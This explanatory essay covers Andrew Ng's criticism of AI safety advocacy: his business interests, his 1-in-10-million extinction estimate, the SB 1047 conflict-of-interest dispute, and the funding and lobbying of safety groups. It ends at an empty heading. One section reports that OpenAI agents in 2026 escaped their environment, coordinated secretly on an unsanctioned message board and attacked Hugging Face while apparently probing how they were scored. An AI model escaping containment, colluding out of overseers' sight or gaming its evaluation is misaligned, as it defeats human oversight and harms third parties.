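# Andrew Ng's criticism of AI safety advocacy groups, their funding and their lobbying

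## Who Andrew Ng is and how his criticism began

Andrew Ng is a British-American computer scientist and entrepreneur, known for his early work on deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) and for online courses that several million people have taken. Since 2023 he has repeatedly criticized people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. He argues that companies, nonprofits and individuals gain from overstating the danger, and that the laws some of them lobby for would stifle AI software that anyone may download and modify.

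Safety advocacy groups, the nonprofits that campaign or lobby for rules against severe AI risks, are one of Ng's several targets. Other critics have linked his complaint to the groups' donors, some of whom belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. Ng began his criticism in letters of June and November 2023, in which he mentioned neither the movement nor any donor.

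### Career and business interests

Ng joined the Stanford faculty in 2002, later directed the university's AI laboratory, and still teaches there as an adjunct professor. Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the rest of his career because he sits on the company's board. He was the founding lead of Google Brain, Google's deep learning project, from 2011 to 2012. In January 2012 he co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses, and from 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese technology company. He then started three businesses in quick succession. DeepLearning.AI teaches AI skills and publishes The Batch, a weekly newsletter that opens with a letter from Ng. LandingAI sells software that interprets images. AI Fund, a venture studio, helps entrepreneurs build new AI companies.

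Ng sits on the boards of two large public companies, Amazon and Coursera. Amazon appointed him a director in April 2024, and its shareholders elected all of the board's nominees, including him, in May 2026, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* (2026). He has chaired Coursera since 2014 and remained chair when it combined with its rival Udemy, as Coursera (2026) announced. In July 2026 Coursera invested $100 million in LearnVector, a new company that Ng founded and runs, which is building AI tutoring for working adults. Axios' *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup* (2026) quoted Coursera's chief executive as saying that a special board committee had reviewed the deal because Ng was involved on both sides.

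Several of these interests bear on AI regulation. LandingAI, LearnVector and the companies in AI Fund's portfolio make products that use AI, which are cheaper to build when free models are plentiful. DeepLearning.AI and Coursera sell courses to people who want to work in the field. Ng complained in his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that talk of extinction was putting students off AI. Amazon builds its own models and rents out dozens more to business customers. On December 1, 2026, it released Ergo, a model that customers can run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data (Amazon, 2026).

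This list alone is not enough to explain Ng's views. He joined Amazon's board ten months after his first letter on extinction risk, so the seat can't explain how his criticism began. The rules he says he wants would apply to finished products, the part of the industry where most of his companies work. If he were thinking only of his portfolio, he might have asked for no rules at all. Still, free models are worth a lot to those companies, and readers should know that when he defends those models.

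### The Statement on AI Risk and the first letter

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced models. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also urgent, and that societies could manage several risks at once.

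The mix of executives and professors among the signatories matters for what Ng said later. A chief executive who calls his own product dangerous may have a commercial reason to do so. University professors are less open to that suspicion, and Ng did not accuse Hinton or Bengio of commercial motives.

Ng replied about a week later in The Batch, sounding more puzzled than hostile. In *Existential Risk?* (2023) he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The risks he did accept were bias, unfairness, inaccurate outputs, lost jobs and the concentration of power. He cited the computer scientist Chris Manning, who had described a quiet majority of AI researchers busy building useful software, and the linguist Emily Bender, who regarded doomsaying as a distraction from harms such as surveillance and labor exploitation. He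 agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that new technologies regularly set off moral panics, but said he worried more than Andreessen did about jobs. He promised to talk to people who took the risk seriously and to report back.

In the one passage about motive, Ng drew on an article by Matteo Wong in The Atlantic to suggest that regulators who spend their time worrying about AI launching nuclear weapons are not spending it on data privacy, transparency or antitrust, where new rules might cost technology companies money. On this account, fear helps big companies by leading to too little regulation of the kind they dislike, but by November he was making nearly the opposite complaint.

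The promised conversations did not change his mind. Ng told the senators in December that he had spoken with many of the leading voices on catastrophic risk and still saw no plausible path to extinction. He also offered a calculation. He split one scenario into three steps and put an upper bound on the chance of each over the next hundred years:

- a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000;
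- the other leading systems fail to notice and stop it: less than 1 in 100;
- the rogue system gains the means to kill every human: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and the answer is sensitive to them. Raising each figure tenfold, which many of the statement's signatories would think modest, gives 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the figures is also valid only if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. An AI system able to hide a murderous goal from its makers might well be able to hide it from other AI systems, in which case 1 in 100 is far too low for the second step. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction. It does let others dispute Ng's view step by step, and he asked for government agencies to receive money to do such estimates properly.

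### Open source and the charge of November 2023

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect it and train it further. A model whose developer publishes the weights is called open-weights. Open source in the strict sense requires more than published weights. BetaKit's *The new AI battle line is drawn* (2026) explained that the makers of open-weights models do not necessarily publish their source code or training data. Ng usually calls both kinds of model "open source".

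The advantages are control and low cost, which Amazon also advertises for Ergo. The drawback is that nobody can recall the file. Nearly every major Western AI company signed a letter defending open-weights models in 2026, but even there they conceded, as Webull reported, that the original developer loses control after release and that later modifications are hard to track or fix.

Ng's second letter, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), was about keeping such releases legal. He published it in November, during a week of meetings with political and business leaders in San Francisco. France and Germany had just held up the European Union's AI Act by objecting to its requirements for companies that build foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. Ng agreed with them. Repeating a point from an earlier letter, he wrote that some companies that would rather not compete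 with open source, and some nonprofits and individuals, were exaggerating AI's risks, and that this gave legislators cover to pass rules in the name of safety that would hamper open source.

The charge amounts to one of regulatory capture, in which an interested party shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public. At a competition conference that the US Justice Department held with Stanford researchers, Ng said some companies were lobbying "under the guise of 'safety'" to stifle open source, according to GovCIO's *Why AI Needs Open Source, Competition Amid Regulation*. This accusation was already common by then. During the British government's AI summit of November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* answered that not every safety rule is an instance of capture, and pointed out that some challengers of the big companies were also asking for government intervention.

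In the November letter, Ng named no company, nonprofit or individual, and gave no example of a legislator who acted on an exaggerated warning. His charge is also in tension with his report that few of the senior US officials he spoke with took extinction seriously, and that the subject tended to produce eye-rolls. They were concerned about disinformation, and one faction wanted to keep open models away from America's adversaries. If that is right, the pressure on open source in Washington in 2023 came in good part from national security concerns, and less from talk of extinction. Ng thought the European Union, unlike Washington, was more worried about extinction than it needed to be.

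### Motors, blenders and bombs

Ng wants governments to regulate applications of AI but not the technology itself. Nearly all his policy views follow from this distinction between a technology, which people can use to solve many problems, and an application, which uses the technology for a particular purpose.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng used the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If a law made manufacturers liable for any harm that anyone did with their motors, they would close or sell motors too weak to be of much use, and blenders and dialysis machines would disappear along with the bombs. An inspector can tell whether a blender is safe by examining it, but nobody can tell that from the motor alone. Ng credited the principle that safety is a property of applications, not models, to the computer scientists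 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

Ng gave the fullest version of his argument in his Senate statement. He criticized a White House executive order of October 2023 for using the amount of computation behind a model as a sign of its risk, which he compared to regulating motors by horsepower. He acknowledged that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either can run a laboratory that makes a bioweapon. Similarly, he argued, small and large models can both give bad medical advice or spread disinformation. Although Ng has a reputation as an opponent of regulation, he proposed fairly demanding rules. They would depend on what an application does and how many people it reaches, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face far heavier duties than a research project with 100. He also wanted Congress to force the largest platforms to give information to government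 agencies, academics and journalists.

### Dangers in the model itself

The standard reply is that some dangers arise from what a model can do, before anyone has built an application with it. Unlike a motor, which does nothing until an engineer designs a machine around it, a general-purpose model needs only a request. If it can find and exploit flaws in software, a user may need only a paragraph of typed instructions to turn it into a weapon, and the law would have no equivalent of a guided bomb maker to regulate. The last good time to check such a model is before its release, and if the weights are released openly, the developer can't recall them.

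Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has compared AI to a different machine, the airplane. Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* (2026) quoted him as writing that frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, should pass technical tests before release, as airplanes do. Ng could fairly answer that an airplane is an application. But a model that can already write code and answer medical questions when it is released is arguably an application too, and much of the dispute is about which of the two machines it resembles more.

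European lawmakers sided with the reply. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, noted that a recital of the AI Act, a passage explaining the law's purpose, lists risks from models themselves, including help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber capability, and loss of human control. The list is evidence that legislators found these risks credible in general-purpose models, though it can't show that they were right. Some risks on this side of the argument could arise without a model being released. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies called for a new approach to regulating the automation of AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). That work happens inside the companies, at the stage that Ng's definition counts as pure technology.

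Two of Ng's answers have some merit. The first is that causing harm often takes much more than a model. Ng told the senators that ChatGPT can explain how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. A bioweapon likewise takes laboratory work that advice does not replace. The second is that it is unreasonable to hold developers liable for something no developer could prevent. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, where he made this argument, he admitted that there was no known defense against users who retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and that people could trick closed models into harmful answers too. His opponents can take the same admission as a reason for caution about releasing the most capable models at all.

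The first answer is weakest for cyberattacks, where the model can do much of the work itself, and Ng has partly conceded this. After Anthropic's model Mythos proved unusually good at finding flaws in software, he wrote in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026) that attackers might exploit those flaws before defenders could fix them, and called this "a legitimate risk". He accepted, as a close call, a White House order under which frontier developers voluntarily share models with the government. He had raised a similar risk in 2023, when he warned of a nation state using advanced AI against a regional bank. But the order responds to what a model can do, whatever product it is used in, so Ng's distinction between technology and application is better understood as a strong presumption than as a rule without exceptions.

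### From companies to a coalition

Ng's criticism took in more targets over the same years. In 2023 he mainly suspected large companies that wanted protection from open source, and to a lesser extent nonprofits and individuals. In June 2024 he urged his readers to speak out against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), a letter in the March 27, 2026 issue of The Batch (2026), he wrote about an "anti-AI coalition". His suspects now included organizations that poll the public to find alarming messages, as well as lobbyists, politicians, companies and people seeking attention. He exempted anyone with a sincere concern, even about extinction. These parties do not all want the same thing, so a motive that fits a company selling a closed model may not fit a nonprofit that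 wants nobody to build the model.

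## Ng's argument that people profit from spreading fear

Ng argues that because AI poses a negligible danger of extinction, something other than evidence must explain much of what some well-informed people say when they call the danger serious. He thinks that incentives explain a good part of it. If the danger is real, though, incentives aren't needed to explain the alarm, because people may simply have found evidence of the danger. Incentives therefore can't help to show that the danger is small. Ng has to show that separately, and he tried to do so in his Senate statement of December 2023.

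### The estimate after the incidents of 2026

Ng told the senators that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen", and that he could no more disprove them than prove that radio waves from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. He also addressed experts' worries, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and writing that people, including some AI scientists, overestimate the chance of unlikely disasters. He preferred step-by-step estimates to averaged opinions, and his own estimate was 1 in 10 million per century. He added that at that rate AI would cause extinction about once in a billion years, which assumes that the risk stays constant while the technology changes. Despite his caveats, he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small".

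In 2023, Ng put the first step, a leading system going rogue with a lethal goal, at less than 1 in 1,000, partly because advanced systems already knew that people want them to obey the law and do no harm. Any such knowledge did not stop OpenAI's agents in July 2026, when they escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The lethal goal, however, remains hypothetical. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Ng's estimate could still hold, but it now has to rest almost entirely on a lethal goal being unlikely.

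The incident casts more doubt on his figure of 1 in 100 for the chance that other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop the rogue one. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents all worked for one company in one evaluation, and a rival's model might have raised the alarm. Still, Ng was counting on other AI systems to act as guards, and more than half of these agents took part in the attack instead. Replacing his 1 in 100 with 1 in 2, and keeping his other numbers, gives an overall chance of 1 in 200,000.

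That is still a small number. The break-in has little bearing on Ng's remaining figure, a 1 in 100 chance that a rogue system gains the means to kill every human, which he thought would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable. So the incident alone isn't enough to justify moving from Ng's view to that of the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent. Irving was writing about smarter-than-human systems in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Most of the gap between their views probably comes from what goals such systems would have and what they could do to achieve them, and today's agents are weak evidence on both points.

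Ng's calculation also leaves out disasters short of extinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Axios quoted him as saying that a genuine loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act".

### Who gains, according to Ng

Ng listed the incentives three times. The first list was in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, his Halloween letter of 2023, and the Senate statement repeated much of it that December. The third was in another Halloween letter, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, which went out by email on October 30, 2024. Together they cover these parties:

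- Large companies can obtain licensing or reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them, because newcomers can't afford to comply. Companies can also impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot, and can present their own product as the safe one.
- Nonprofits can raise funds to fight "phantoms" that they conjured up themselves.
- Individuals can gain attention, which brings speaking fees.
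- Legislators can attract campaign contributions by acting tough on technology companies, and can pose as saviors.
- People who sell compliance services gain customers when lawmakers place burdens on AI developers.

Ng included nonprofits in both of his 2023 lists but not in his 2024 list, in which he set out to explain the behavior of "some AI scientists and developers". His case against nonprofits in these documents is one sentence in each of the two from 2023, and he names no organization and quotes no fundraising appeal.

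In the 2024 letter, Ng also describes a process that requires no dishonesty. He had seen people begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. He thought some of them then kept going because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This is plausible, and it would mislead the speaker as much as the audience. It could equally affect someone known for calling the danger science fiction.

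Ng qualified this argument a good deal. In 2023 he did not doubt that many worried people were sincere. In a 2024 letter he wrote that the motivations behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess", that he therefore rarely made issues personal, and that people should argue for or against policies on their merits. He encouraged everyone to be open about their own motives and said he was strongly in favor of the AI community and open source, though he did not mention his companies. Taken at his word, he was giving a reason to be wary of warnings in general rather than judging any individual who gives them, though the same letter makes one exception.

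### The conflict of interest over SB 1047

As an example of the compliance business, Ng linked to what he called a "concerning, undisclosed conflict of interest" involving a prominent backer of SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed a month earlier. The quotation is from the email version of The Batch (2024); the web version omits "undisclosed". Ng did not name the backer, but the description fits Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, had made the same accusation against Hendrycks in July 2024.

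Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. The bill required outside audits of large models, and Pirate Wires argued that he stood to profit from a market he was helping to create. Hendrycks replied that the auditors would check whether a developer had done what it said, much as an accounting firm would, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that auditors need test results, which Gray Swan's product Shade could supply. This was a fair point, since a company can make money from an audit law without auditing anyone. The word "undisclosed" also has some basis, since Hendrycks testified for the bill on July 2, two weeks before Gray Swan announced its public launch.

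On July 25, nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company added that it held no position on SB 1047 and would never become a compliance auditor. Fortune (2024) also reported that he had promised to divest. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, put the stake's value at about $20 million on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Gray Swan gave no figure, and a stake in such a young company is hard to price. Hendrycks also advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and he told TIME that he takes a salary of $1 a year and holds no equity there.

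Ng told his readers about the conflict three months after Hendrycks had promised to end it, but didn't mention the promise. Critics were right to raise the conflict in July, when Hendrycks had a stake in a safety company and was campaigning for a safety law. By October it was poor evidence that money drives the alarm, because Hendrycks had been willing to give up the money and had kept supporting the bill. He did keep his influence, which Ng also counts as a reward for spreading fear, but anyone who wins a policy argument keeps their influence too.

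### The warnings of September 2026

The accusation returned to the news two years later, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He warned that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. Coxon anticipated Ng's reply. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, adding that many executives and senior researchers say milder things to the press than in private.

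Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, also now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. The AI company employees' July statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. It passed 1,200 signatures within a day or so, and the signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, explained as coordinating to slow AI progress.

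Ng told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He said that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and that it was doing so again. In a September 17 article for The Next Web, Constantin wrote that Ng saw a campaign where the outlet's own reporting had found "imitation rather than coordination". Coxon's resignation post had reached 150 million views, and within days tech workers were copying its format for jokes. Ng's argument could still be right, because people can each gain from sounding the alarm without coordinating. But the finding contradicts the most damaging version of the charge, that companies planned the wave of warnings.

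Two other well-known skeptics spoke up in the following weeks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 percent and said that the leaders who warn of one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Nvidia would lose chip sales in a slowdown. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said that he had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun's accusation differs from Huang's and Ng's because it implies that Amodei believes his own warnings.

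### Alexander's reply and the surveys

Alexander answered the cynics in October. He argued that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

Much of his evidence concerns people who gave up money or position. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions. Among the leaders, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI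 organizations could cooperate, which is roughly what he asked for in 2026.

These dates are strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fear to sell a product, but weaker evidence against regulatory capture. Someone can believe for 13 years that AI is dangerous and still prefer the safety rules that his own company can most easily afford. SB 1047 is a better test of regulatory capture. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic supported it only after the bill's sponsors had taken its feedback into account. The opposition from three of the biggest companies suggests that they did not expect the bill to protect them from smaller competitors.

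Alexander also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led this survey since 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives her somewhat lower figures for the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The median answer was 5 percent on three versions of the question and 10 percent on a fourth, so Alexander's figure may reflect a rise in concern or the choice of one version. Even 5 percent is 500,000 times Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million, although the respondents were also counting disempowerment and every route to it.

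A rival survey partly supports Ng. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024 which one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent alignment and control, while 11 percent named malicious use. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues objected that Grace's questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already criticized the framing of the 2023 survey.

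Both results can be accurate, because people do not always worry most about the worst outcome they think possible. Yet someone who seriously believed in a 5 percent chance of human extinction would hardly worry more about misinformation. Many researchers are probably not firmly committed to their percentages, which is a reason to share Ng's distrust of averaged opinions but not to adopt his number, since O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask anyone for a probability.

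Response rates were low in both surveys. Grace's was 15 percent in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started, and the final sample is about 4 percent of the 99,516 people they invited. Worried people may have been more likely to answer Grace's survey, so she looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 percent. She has also responded to the suspicion that the survey favors its funders' views, saying that much of the money goes to paying respondents so that fewer unconcerned people decline to take part.

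### Companies, nonprofits and the weight of a motive

Most of these replies defend companies. Amodei's views in 2013 and the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google to SB 1047 are irrelevant to whether a nonprofit exaggerates danger to raise money. Christiano and Kokotajlo, whom Alexander cites, both left OpenAI and founded nonprofits, so they moved from one accused group to the other.

The nonprofits' better defense is that several of their leading figures could have earned more elsewhere. Kokotajlo put $2 million at risk before founding one, and Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan while running another. The academics in Grace's survey, most of whom have no safety group to fund, are on average far more worried than Ng. This makes it unlikely that the groups invented the danger to raise money. But money can distort a debate even when nobody exaggerates. If donors give to the organizations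 that are already the most alarmed, those organizations grow and the public hears more from them.

How much a motive should count against a claim depends on whether the listener can check the claim. Ng's estimate is open to inspection, and anyone can dispute its factors without knowing what he owns. Irving's 50 percent is different for most readers, who have to take his word for it or leave it. What his word is worth follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

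odds after hearing the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

If someone would profit enough from a warning about AI to give it whether or not the danger is real, the warning should not change what listeners believe. A motive to exaggerate does not make a person less likely to give the warning when the danger is real than when it isn't. Showing that a company or a nonprofit gains from fear can therefore justify disregarding its warning, but it doesn't make the warning evidence that AI is safe.

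The same formula applies to reassurance, since Ng's business interests would give him reason to call the warnings overblown whether or not they were. His evidence that fear puts students off the field came from courses designed by Kira Learning, a company in AI Fund's portfolio, as he told readers of The Batch in 2023. Huang has a larger financial interest than Ng, and LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, by Alexander's account. A listener who discounts everyone with money at stake is left mainly with academics and people who gave up their equity. Those who gave up equity are mostly alarmed. The academics disagree about how much the danger matters but rarely put it anywhere near 1 in 10 million. Following Ng's advice to argue on the merits means examining his estimate, particularly his reliance on other AI systems to stop a rogue one. He would now have to defend that reliance in light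 of what happened at Hugging Face.

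## Who funds the safety groups and how they test their messages

Ng told US senators in 2023 that some nonprofits raise money to fight phantoms, but he did not say who funds them. He named no donors in his March 2026 letter on "anti-AI propaganda" either, and he called the one organization whose research he discussed there only "a UK group". The charge that rich donors have bought the debate about AI comes instead from Politico's reporters in 2023, from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, and from David Sacks, who made it in November 2025 while he was President Trump's AI adviser. Ng credited Weiss-Blatt's newsletter with pointing him to the British group's study.

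### From donors to congressional offices

The biggest donor in these accounts is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) gave amounts for these grants:

| Recipient | What it is | Open Philanthropy's grants |
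|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI developer | $30 million in 2017, for safety work |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Georgetown University think tank | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Nonprofit that places fellows in government | nearly $3 million in 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety | Safety advocacy group | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
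| RAND | Think tank | $5.5 million for AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |

The grants total about $151 million. Almost two thirds went to the Georgetown center and about 3 percent to the Center for AI Safety, the only recipient in the table that campaigns for safety laws. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's influence on Washington came more through think tanks and congressional staff than through campaigners.

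Horizon was the most direct route into Congress. A 1970 federal law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or in government agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside the $3 million for Horizon's first fellows, and by October 2023 fellows were working for all three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require developers of advanced AI to obtain a license. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation".

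Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows. But Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that the program valued ideological diversity. Senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions, and one of the three fellows working for Schumer's lieutenants dealt mainly with biotechnology.

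This is good evidence that one donor's money bought access to lawmakers. There is weaker evidence that it changed their minds. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, wrote a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. When he emailed it to people in April 2023, he asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the plan was not final. After Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". RAND denied that any funder could influence its conclusions.

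The critics Politico quoted had two worries. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, much as Ng had suggested in his first letter. She also thought that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which is closer to what Ng has argued since. Open Philanthropy had ties to both companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board, without a financial interest, according to Levine. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from the investment into his philanthropy, which largely answers the suspicion that he was after profit, but not Raji's point about competition. Levine replied to her that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies but not small ones, which would not have to follow them. Whether small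 companies would be exempt depends on which models a law covers.

### What the billion dollars counts

Sacks made the much larger claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI, and he based this on Weiss-Blatt's research. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that, by Weiss-Blatt's count, a few donors in the effective altruism movement have given more than $1 billion. They include Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and who was later convicted of fraud. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest source.

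The total covers efforts to study existential risk from AI and to reduce it. Besides persuasion, this includes university laboratories and technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Roytburg doesn't separate research from lobbying, so the figure can't be used as a measure of lobbying. Sacks called it "propaganda money", but that term would not fit a grant to a computer science department.

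Weiss-Blatt's map of the field shows hundreds of organizations, and she concludes that the movement is top-down rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". They could both be partly right. Hundreds of groups can disagree and work separately while depending on the same few donors, and a group that expects to apply for another grant has some reason to stay close to those donors' views. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, and said it supported nonpartisan work on managing them.

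Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show what effect the donors had. Adelstein objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. A survey by the Seismic Foundation supports his objection. Any effort by the donors to spread fear of rogue AI seems to have had little success, since public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology entrepreneur.

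Politico's account still holds despite this objection because it does not depend on the public. A few dozen experts and staffers might be enough to shape a bill that most voters have never heard of. The forum post itself gives an example from Britain, where a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred members of Parliament to back AI safety measures publicly.

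### Election money and lobbyists

The industry has far outspent the safety side on elections. According to the forum post, a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, has $125 million from people and companies aligned with OpenAI and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The main group opposing it is Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic. The first figure is about six times the second, though the $20 million is a single donation and not Public First Action's total.

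The $20 million does not fit anyone's theory well. It came from an AI developer, so it fits Ng's suspicion of companies that ask for regulation better than Sacks's picture of altruist billionaires. But allies of another leading developer gave a larger sum to the other side, which is as hard to reconcile with regulatory capture as OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047.

The post also gives a figure of 3,570 registered federal lobbyists working on AI, which may include lobbyists for hospitals, universities and safety groups. In Britain, according to the post, AI companies and their allies had more than 530 meetings at ministerial level and outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. The safety groups spend little on publicity by comparison. They have been recruiting online video makers to warn about rogue AI, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, planned to spend $100,000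 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A year of spending at that rate would equal about 1 percent of what the industry's super PAC has.

Advocates sometimes make a more dramatic comparison, between safety funding and all AI funding. *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) puts civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1 percent of the global total. Most of that total pays for chips, buildings and engineers, so the percentage is weak evidence of who is winning the argument. Weiss-Blatt's billion is also weak evidence, but it exaggerates the safety side's strength. It is eight times the super PAC's money, but donors gave it over many years and much of it went to research.

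### Ng's letter of March 2026

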